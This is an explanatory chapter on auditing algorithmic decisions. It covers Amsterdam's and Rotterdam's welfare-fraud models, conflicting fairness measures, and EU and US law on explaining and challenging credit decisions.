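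An audit of decisions must also examine the training data. Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, notes that over half of these were labelled "investigation worthy". Caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, the model could have learned to do the same.

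The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

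To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications labelled worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model in a live pilot. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. By contrast, the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam describes a model that seemed to outperform the old method,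 with fewer false positives, and a bias analysis that was inconclusive. The city could not rule out discrimination, and the alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023. Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers.

No one could have predicted this by reading the model's curves more closely, because the curves contain no information about who would apply in 2023 or how many of those applications would be in order.

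### Who was worse off under the first model

Lighthouse Reports published error figures for the first model, before reweighting. They imply the following counts per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating (true positives, TP) | 354 | 209 |
| Flagged, but not worth investigating (false positives, FP) | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating (false negatives, FN) | 243 | 261 |
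| Not flagged, and not worth investigating (true negatives, TN) | 226 | 393 |

These counts yield several measures of fairness, and they disagree about which group the model treated worse.

| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | FP / all | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
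| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

An applicant whose papers are in order would care most about the false positive rate, her chance of an undeserved investigation. An investigator opening a flagged file would look at the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are mistaken, which was higher for Dutch applicants. Someone who thinks the city should investigate all groups equally often, whatever it finds, would want the same share of each group flagged.

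Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. But a model can meet this definition and still flag blameless people in one group at a higher rate than in another. Out of every 1,000 applicants, 530 were blameless Dutch people and 403 were blameless non-Dutch people. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 people in each group, it would have met the city's definition exactly, but it would have flagged 34% of the blameless non-Dutch applicants and 26% of the blameless Dutch ones.

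### Why the measures conflict

The groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of applications labelled worth investigating. It was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that the base rate ties the error measures together in any yes-or-no classifier. Let p be the base rate, d the false discovery rate and m the share of investigation-worthy cases that the model misses. The true positives are then p(1 − m) of the group. Every true positive comes with d / (1 − d) false positives, and the blameless make up 1 − p of the group, so

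false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × d / (1 − d) × (1 − m)

For non-Dutch applicants, the false positive rate is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or 0.44. If the model had had the same false discovery rate and the same share of missed cases for Dutch applicants, only the first factor would have changed, to 0.89, and their false positive rate would have been 0.26. The two groups' false positive rates would still have been very different, even with the other two measures equal.

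The three measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) sets out. This holds even when the scores are well calibrated, so that 0.70 means a 70% chance in both groups. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), with base rates of 50% and 30% and a cut-off of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%.

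The theorem rules out closing every gap at once, but a more accurate model could narrow all of them. It therefore doesn't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. That trade-off did occur in Amsterdam, where reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants while the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also widened, and the city had not checked for that.

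Mathematics can't determine which measure of fairness to use, so somebody has to choose one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false positive rates matter most when an error means detaining someone who would not have offended, and that calibration matters most when a doctor reads the score. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. An auditor should at least choose the measure before seeing the results and then report the others too, because an organisation that chooses afterwards can usually find one that it passes.

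### Eight steps and the access they need

An audit of decisions can go through these steps in order.

| Step | What the auditor asks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What happens to people because of the output, and is that justified? | Policy documents, staff, and people affected |
| 2. Labels | Were the training outcomes correct? | Case files, labels, and how each case was selected |
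| 3. Outcomes by group | Who bears the errors? | Decisions, true outcomes and group membership, or totals from them |
| 4. Paired inputs | Does changing one fact change the output? | Permission to run the model, and realistic records |
| 5. Threshold | Is the cut-off in the right place? | Scores matched with outcomes |
| 6. Human review | Do people correct the model or just follow it? | Logs of scores, reviews and final decisions |
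| 7. Drift | Do earlier results still hold? | Dated model versions and repeated outcome figures |
| 8. Appeals | What do the people affected say went wrong? | Appeals, their results and the reasons |

None of these steps requires seeing inside the model, although doing so can help with several. The case of Rotterdam shows how far an auditor can get with that access. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model made of 500 boosted trees, with 315 inputs, to rank its welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and it investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the trained model after almost two years of requests. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of the data in a web file whose source code turned out to contain the actual records.

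The reporters now had the model, code and training data, which is more than most auditors get. But the records did not include the labels showing who had committed fraud. Without them, the reporters could not carry out the third step, though they could carry out the fourth in detail. They could show that the model gave women higher scores than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often.

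*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that defendants and independent experts could not fully examine the basis of a COMPAS reoffending score. Journalists at ProPublica could still test the scores without the formula by comparing them with later arrests. They found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

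Amsterdam found a way to let outsiders audit outcomes without releasing personal records. Reporters wrote the tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement is the first of its kind. The totals covered eight demographic groupings at three stages of the project, before and after reweighting. The reporters had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. An auditor who wanted firmer evidence could ask to be present when the tests are run, or ask for an independent body to hold the data.

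Documents alone can mislead an auditor. The Smart Check entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and picks out applications better than staff do. The entry lists the algorithm as out of use but doesn't include the pilot's results.

### Purpose

An auditor has to judge a flag from Smart Check as a decision in its own right, even though the flag only recommended an investigation and several employees handled a case before anyone refused a benefit. A stressful investigation is itself a harm, and a delayed payment can push someone into debt.

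Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, and in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. By its figures, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and it considered it disproportionate to use everyone's personal data to find them. Lower error rates would not have answered this objection. In 2020, a court in The Hague applied a similar test to SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court ruled that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy.

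A model's purpose also affects which features are acceptable. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent committee that reviewed Rotterdam's model. The committee would allow more features if the city used the results to help people correct mistakes in their paperwork than if it treated them as suspects.

An audit should compare the model with whatever would replace it. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it returned to a process that its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Dropping the model may have been the right choice, but it didn't end unequal treatment.

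### Labels

Every figure in the error tables depends on the labels being right. Suppose caseworkers had been harsher with non-Dutch applicants and had wrongly labelled 50 of the 354 true positives in that group as worth investigating. The group's false positives would rise from 177 to 227, and its false discovery rate from 33% to 43%, above the Dutch rate of 40%. Non-Dutch applicants would then be worse off on the one measure that had been worse for Dutch applicants. The base rates would also move closer together, which would weaken the conflict between the measures.

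An auditor can check for this by giving a random sample of case files to new reviewers who don't know the original label or, as far as possible, the applicant's background. The auditor also needs to know how each case got into the data. Rotterdam combined random checks with anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more fraud than other methods, and more tips concern women than men, the model may learn to associate women with fraud even if women and men commit it equally often.

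About half the people in Rotterdam's training data were labeled as fraud cases, compared with 21% in a random sample. Age was the most important feature in the model, but only 52 people in the data were under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud, so a high score might partly have reflected trouble with forms.

### Outcomes by group

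Organisations often investigate only the cases that a model flags, so they never learn about the ones it missed. Amsterdam counted an application as a true negative if neither the model nor a caseworker flagged it for investigation, which is weaker evidence than an investigation that found nothing. El Aazani and colleagues recommend mixing in random checks to prevent a model's flags from becoming self-confirming. Such checks also give an auditor a fair estimate of the base rates.

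Small samples are another difficulty. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, it would occur about 3% of the time. An auditor therefore needs the counts as well as the percentages. The city may have been right to call its analysis inconclusive.

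Testing one characteristic at a time can also hide bias that depends on a combination of characteristics. A model could wrongly flag 20% of Dutch men and foreign women, but 10% of foreign men and Dutch women. If the four groups were the same size, the rate would be 15% for men, women, Dutch people and foreigners alike. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave biases of this kind in place. The reporters received totals for separate characteristics, which can't reveal these biases.

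Audits of systems in real use are still rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined five years of decisions at a public employment service and tracked disparities across recruitment stages and over time. It found few earlier independent evaluations.

### Paired inputs

Rotterdam's model took gender as an input, so the reporters could test its effect directly. They made two copies of the training records, one listing everyone as a man and the other listing everyone as a woman, and scored both. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag people when they were listed as women. Women's scores averaged 0.01 higher than men's in the real records, but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed, so women's other characteristics had partly hidden the effect.

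Parents, by contrast, made up 1.7 times as large a share of the high-risk group as of the data, but setting everyone's number of children to one led to an over-representation of only 1.09. Most of the difference came from features that tend to go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship.

An auditor who alters records has to make sure they still describe people who could exist. For example, a person with two children must also count as a parent. The reporters found more than 130 such dependencies in the city's code, but some of their hypothetical people were still unlikely, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

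Smart Check had no input for nationality, so this step would have found nothing about nationality. An auditor who stopped there would have cleared a model that was 30% more likely to wrongly flag foreigners.

### The threshold

A cut-off implies a judgement about which error is worse. If B is the benefit of investigating an application that warrants it, C is the harm of investigating one that doesn't, and p is the probability that it does, an investigation is worthwhile when

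p × B > (1 − p) × C

At a cut-off of 0.56, C / B is 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. If the scores were accurate probabilities, Amsterdam would have been treating a wrongful investigation as slightly worse than a missed case.

But the model was trained on data in which over half the cases were worth investigating. Suppose the true share among applicants was 7%, and that the two kinds of application otherwise looked the same as in training. The odds for each score must then be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which turns 1.27 into about 0.10. A score of 0.56 would mean a probability of only 9%, and the same cut-off would imply that a wrongful investigation is a tenth as bad as a missed case. This is a rough estimate, because the 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged, but it shows that a cut-off can imply a weighting of the two errors that nobody chose.

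Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold in the pilot was too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but not necessarily the bias against Dutch applicants. An auditor should therefore repeat the outcome tests at several thresholds.

### Human review, drift and appeals

According to the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether an application flagged by Smart Check deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide. Whether such checks protect anyone depends on what the reviewers do. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, discusses a German case in which bank staff formally made the decisions but refused almost every applicant with a poor credit score. If 40% of flags later prove unfounded and the first reviewer dismisses only 2%, the reviewer is catching few of the unfounded ones. An auditor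 can test how much the model's recommendation influences reviewers by hiding it in a random sample of cases and comparing their decisions with their usual ones.

An audit also applies only to the version and period it covered. Rotterdam retrained its model every year. In Amsterdam, reweighting appeared to work in a test on older applications but not in the pilot. The applicants might have changed, the correction might have gone too far, or the difference might have been partly due to chance. Results can depend just as much on how a developer divides the data. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, one measure of bias fell from 0.40 to 0.16 when the test set mixed old and new cases instead of containing only the newest. Before looking for gradual change, an auditor should run the same case twice to check that the results match. The city of Nissewaard abandoned its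 algorithm for detecting welfare fraud after a review found that it gave different results for the same input, according to a reply to questions in the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

Appeals can reveal a fault that no one inside the organisation was looking for. In 2023 journalists claimed that more than 95% of the students appealing against decisions by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, had a migration background. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* later found statistical support for indirect discrimination in the agency's checks. The 95% figure was a reason to investigate but didn't measure bias, because some groups may appeal more readily than others. People who never learn that a model selected them can't appeal, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

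### Where explanations help

Once an outcome test has found a gap between groups, an explanation can help locate its source. For an additive model like Smart Check, the calculation is exact. The difference between two groups' average scores, in log-odds, is the sum over all terms of

average contribution in group A − average contribution in group B

If foreign applicants scored 0.40 higher on average, the number of addresses might account for 0.25 of the difference, earlier benefits for 0.20 and assets for −0.05. This calculation requires each applicant's nationality, which the model never used. The auditor would start with the addresses and check whether people with many addresses have more errors in their applications, in both groups, or whether caseworkers had been more suspicious of them.

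About 20 features in Rotterdam's model concerned language, and the reporters suspected that these features were proxies for ethnicity. When the reporters changed them together, the model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. The city later agreed that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for a migration background. The reporters also found a fault in the input data. Many people had the language code "0", which raised their chances of a high score, and the city could not tell the reporters what the code meant.

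If the auditor recommends removing a proxy, the developer has to retrain the model and repeat the outcome tests, because another feature may replace the proxy, as "bamboo" did in the bird classifier. In US fair lending, auditors also compare the model with alternatives that might predict as well with smaller gaps between groups.

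## What the law accepts as an explanation of a decision

If the lender refuses the woman who scored 0.46, the law may require it to give her reasons, to let her challenge the decision, and to show that its system treats groups of people fairly. Each of these duties requires different evidence, but people often confuse them because an "explainable" model seems to satisfy all three.

| Duty | What the lender has to provide | What an attribution can contribute |
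|---|---|---|
| Give reasons | The main facts behind this refusal, in words she can understand | The main factors in her score, if tests show that the method finds them |
| Allow a challenge | Someone who can hear her objections and change the decision | A pointer to the facts worth disputing |
| Prove fairness | Decisions and outcomes for many people, compared by group | Clues to the source of a gap that someone has already measured |

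### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and that a computer makes without human involvement. The leading judgment on what this phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

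When CK asked for the logic, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received enough information, but the company told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

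CK went back to court, where an expert listed the information the company should give her, including her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different inputs count the same. The expert also wanted her to have a year's worth of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice, which the Austrian court asked for guidance, instead found that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, even if the model is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible.

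This standard rules out two kinds of explanation discussed earlier. A list of the applicant's paths through several hundred trees would be faithful to the model but unintelligible. A fluent sentence about her debts would not describe what the lender applied if her score depended on something else.

For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling an applicant that she would have passed with $2,000 more income. The Court also required that people can understand which of their data the company used. It left the Austrian court to decide whether a counterfactual explanation would be enough for CK. An attribution seems less likely to be enough by itself, because an applicant can't work out from a SHAP value for income how much income she would have needed.

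A company can't avoid the duty to explain a decision by claiming a trade secret. If it thinks an explanation would reveal one, or would expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access in such cases. An authority with the underlying records might also be able to check whether an explanation is faithful to how the decision was made, which an applicant who sees only a short explanation can't do.

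### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk AI system, a category that includes credit scoring. *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Gilles and colleagues, 2025) summarises Article 86 as letting people obtain a "clear and meaningful" explanation when such a system adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a loan officer's refusal based on a credit score.

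It is unclear whether the applicant could use this right in late 2026. The EU's Omnibus law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, which suggests that its original date of August 2026 still stands. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so if the postponement also covers the rules that define them, the right would have no effect until December 2027. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

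Even a willing developer may find it hard to write a "clear and meaningful" explanation. Abba Omar and colleagues asked 124 people on a graduate course to explain a smartphone tool that screens for diabetic eye disease, for an audience that included doctors, nurses and patients. Each participant received a policy on explanations in one of six versions, which differed in length and stated purpose. Most participants could use software such as SHAP competently, but the researchers judged that most of the explanations meant little to people without technical training. The wording of the policy made hardly any difference, and explanations that complied better with it were not generally more meaningful.

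The participants were students on one course, and professional teams might do better with help from designers and users. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the output of an explanation tool as the explanation itself. According to Abba Omar and colleagues, users tend not to want technical detail and care more about whether a model was involved, what data it used and whether third parties have audited it.

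### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

US lenders must send a refused applicant an *adverse action notice* with the principal reasons for the decision. The duty comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Regulation B implements. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), the lender must name specific factors, and official guidance discourages listing more than four. The lender doesn't have to reveal its decision rules or explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A notice could therefore give "length of employment" as a reason without stating how long would have been enough, which is less information than the counterfactual that the Court of Justice had in mind.

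The lender also has some freedom in choosing the reasons. Official guidance allows it to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or with people who only just passed. In the earlier SHAP example, a similar choice of baseline made the same income count against the applicant instead of for her. The lender's choice could therefore determine whether income appears on the notice, and either notice could be lawful and faithful to the model.

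Before writing the notice, lenders usually group related features from the attribution and translate them into standard phrases called *reason codes*. This makes the notice easier to read, but four phrases leave out far more of a model with a thousand features than of a scorecard. The lender must also add any reason that did not come from the model. For example, if it automatically refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, an attribution of the score will not include that rule.

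Interactions between features also make it hard to state the reasons for a decision. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments indicate much more risk when the mortgage is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. A notice that mentions only late payments leaves out part of the reason, but one that also mentions the balance might lead the applicant to pay down her mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

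In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders to validate any method that explains a complex model approximately. It did not specify how to validate the method or how accurate it had to be. The agency has since revised Regulation B. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons lenders give in adverse action notices.

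### Testing whether tools find the reasons

The main evidence on whether explanation tools can supply these reasons comes from a study that FinRegLab, a non-profit that studies financial technology, and researchers at Stanford published in 2022 and updated in 2023. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also ran open-source tools themselves. Using US credit records for 2009 to 2017, they built four models, ranging from a logistic regression with just over forty features to a neural network with several hundred.

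To test adverse action notices, Blattner and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10%, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name four features that drove each refusal. Nobody knew the correct answers, so they used two indirect tests of fidelity, their word for faithfulness.

1. **Nearest neighbour.** The researchers looked for another applicant who was as similar as possible on the four named features. If the model refused him too, those features might account for the refusal. If it accepted him, something else must have mattered. A good tool should find fewer accepted neighbours than four features picked at random.
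2. **Perturbation.** They improved the named features and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. For a good tool, it should fall further than when they changed random features, or features closely correlated with the named ones.

The tests complement each other. Suppose a tool names a feature that the model ignores but that closely tracks arrears. People who match on that feature will tend to match on arrears, so the tool could do well on the first test. It would fail the second, because changing an ignored feature has no effect.

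Five companies completed this task, and the researchers added four open-source versions.

| How the tool chose its four features | Company tools | Open-source versions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 3 | 1 | Good for simple and complex models |
| Largest SHAP values, ignoring the sign | 1 | 1 | Good for simple models, poor for complex ones |
| LIME | 1 | 2 | Good for simple models, poor for complex ones |

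The sign of each feature's contribution matters because a refusal notice should list only what counted against the applicant. Suppose arrears raised her predicted risk by 0.05, card balances raised it by 0.03, and a long credit history lowered it by 0.06. A tool that ignores the sign would give the long credit history as the main reason for refusing her.

The good tools mostly agreed with one another. When they differed on complex models, it was often because one tool identified payments 30 days late and another identified payments 60 or 90 days late. Most disagreements disappeared once the researchers grouped such features, which is an argument for broad reason codes.

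These results are more encouraging than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that SHAP predicted a model's responses little better than guessing. But Bilodeau and colleagues tested how the output responds to small changes in one feature, whereas the FinRegLab study tested only whether the features a tool chose were better than random or correlated ones. A tool can pass that test without finding the most important features. Even for the best tools, changing the chosen features one at a time had only modest effects on complex models, which rely a little on each of hundreds of inputs.

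The credit bureau that supplied the data also required the researchers to hide some feature names from the companies, so the study could not test the translation into reason codes. The models had not gone through the repeated testing that a lender would do before release. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase, a large lender.

### Challenging a refusal

A person who knows the reasons for a decision still needs a way to contest it. When the GDPR allows an automated decision on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires that the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated the explanation as a means of using these rights, because people can't use them effectively if they don't understand why they were refused.

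An attribution can help the applicant decide what to dispute. If it shows that four months in her job counted heavily against her, and she has been there for four years, she knows which record to correct. She has a separate right under Article 15 to see her data, which is useful when the error is in a field that the explanation leaves out. If the record is right, she might still object that four months in a job is a poor reason to refuse a loan. The lender would then have to defend its use of that feature with evidence about who repays, and someone would need the authority to overrule the score.

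US notices are meant partly to help people find errors in their credit reports and manage their finances. Many applicants also want to know how to get approved next time, but current US rules do not require lenders to tell them. In the FinRegLab study, researchers asked companies to find a realistic path to approval within a year for each of the 3,000 applicants. They told the companies which features could change in that time, in which direction, and how much people's records typically change in a year.

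For complex models, the suggested changes often failed to reverse the refusal unless they were very numerous or impractically large. Some changes that reversed it in the model might also fail in real life. An applicant advised to pay off her credit cards might do so with a personal loan, which could cancel much of the benefit. Blattner and colleagues conclude that reliable advice would require knowing how people's finances change together, which the model doesn't contain. A counterfactual can therefore satisfy a duty to explain without giving useful advice.

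### Disparate impact after July 2026

The reason a lender gives for a decision doesn't show how it treats other applicants, and neither does a successful appeal. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the practice serves a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

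For almost fifty years, Regulation B stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit, meaning disparate impact. The CFPB removed that statement in a rule that was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July. The new rule states that ECOA does not provide for disparate-impact liability. According to *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, the agency had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

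NCLC, a consumer law organisation, objects that the CFPB's reading contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will accept that reading. For now, a lender whose model refuses far more people in one group faces much less risk from the CFPB if nobody can show intent to discriminate.

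Attributions are poor evidence of either disparate impact or intentional discrimination. A model can have a disparate impact through proxies even if race receives zero attribution or isn't an input. The algorithm searches for the most predictive features, so any intent to discriminate would be that of the people who built and approved the model. An attribution might show that the model relies heavily on a feature that closely tracks race, but investigators would still have to find out why the lender kept that feature.

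### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the effects test, a lender whose model had a disparate impact had a reason to look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that meets the same business need with a smaller gap between groups. Lenders traditionally used explanations to identify the features that contributed most to the gap, then dropped or changed those features. The FinRegLab study compared this approach with automated searches.

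One of its measures was the *adverse impact ratio*, the approval rate of the minority group divided by that of the majority group. If a lender approves 45% of minority applicants and 60% of majority applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC.

Some tools did identify features that accounted for much of the gap, in that giving both groups the same distribution of those features reduced it considerably. But dropping a few of the top features and retraining barely improved fairness and made the models significantly less accurate. An earlier workshop paper from the study, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), also titled *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports the same result. The retrained models probably relied on other features instead, as the bird classifier did with "bamboo". Retraining without a feature also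 changes the model itself, whereas equalising the feature changes only the data.

The automated searches did much better. One method, which the researchers built themselves, trains the model to minimise

prediction error + λ × difference between the groups' scores

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Higher values allow more error to make the gap smaller, so a lender can train a series of models and choose among them. Another method adds a second model that evaluates the gap during training and feeds the result back. A third tries many combinations of features and training settings without using anyone's group membership, and a compliance team then compares the results. These methods reduced the gap substantially with less loss of accuracy, and they kept working on new data with a different mix of applicants. No method was best for every model and measure.

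To find a fairer model, the lender needs to measure the gap and search widely, but it doesn't need to explain the gap first. It also needs data on group membership, or estimates of it, at least to evaluate the results. US lenders generally may not collect such data outside mortgages and small business loans, so they often infer race from names and addresses. Some lenders also worry that using group data in training could count as disparate treatment. FinRegLab reports that lenders who use these methods tend to restrict them to compliance staff.

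Regulators had never settled how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model. Some people suggested using the lender's own standards. For example, a lender that would normally release any model with an AUC of at least 0.86 could hardly object to a fairer one that scored 0.865. In 2023, CFPB officials called rigorous searches for fairer models "a critical component" of compliance. Lenders have less reason to search after the 2026 rule.

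### What US bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors worry instead that a faulty model could lose the bank money. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7. The Fed issued the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

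Under the guidance, banks should check a model's *conceptual soundness*, which includes "key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection". Where it is impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Before 2026, as FinRegLab reported, some people doubted that a model could be conceptually sound if reviewers did not understand every feature and relationship in it. The new wording seems to require less understanding than that, and it lets banks either explain a model or compare it with others.

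Banks should also carry out *outcomes analysis*, which "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes". For example, a lender would check whether about 8% of borrowers with a predicted default risk of 8% defaulted. Banks should do this for models from outside vendors too, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. An attribution can't replace this check, because it describes how the model reached 8%, not whether that figure was right.

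The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), so it covers a boosted-tree credit model but not a language model that reads applications and recommends refusals. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a request for information on banks' use of AI, including both excluded types.

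The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its section on outcomes analysis does not mention comparing groups. A bank could follow all the guidance, find its predictions accurate overall, and never learn whether it refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.
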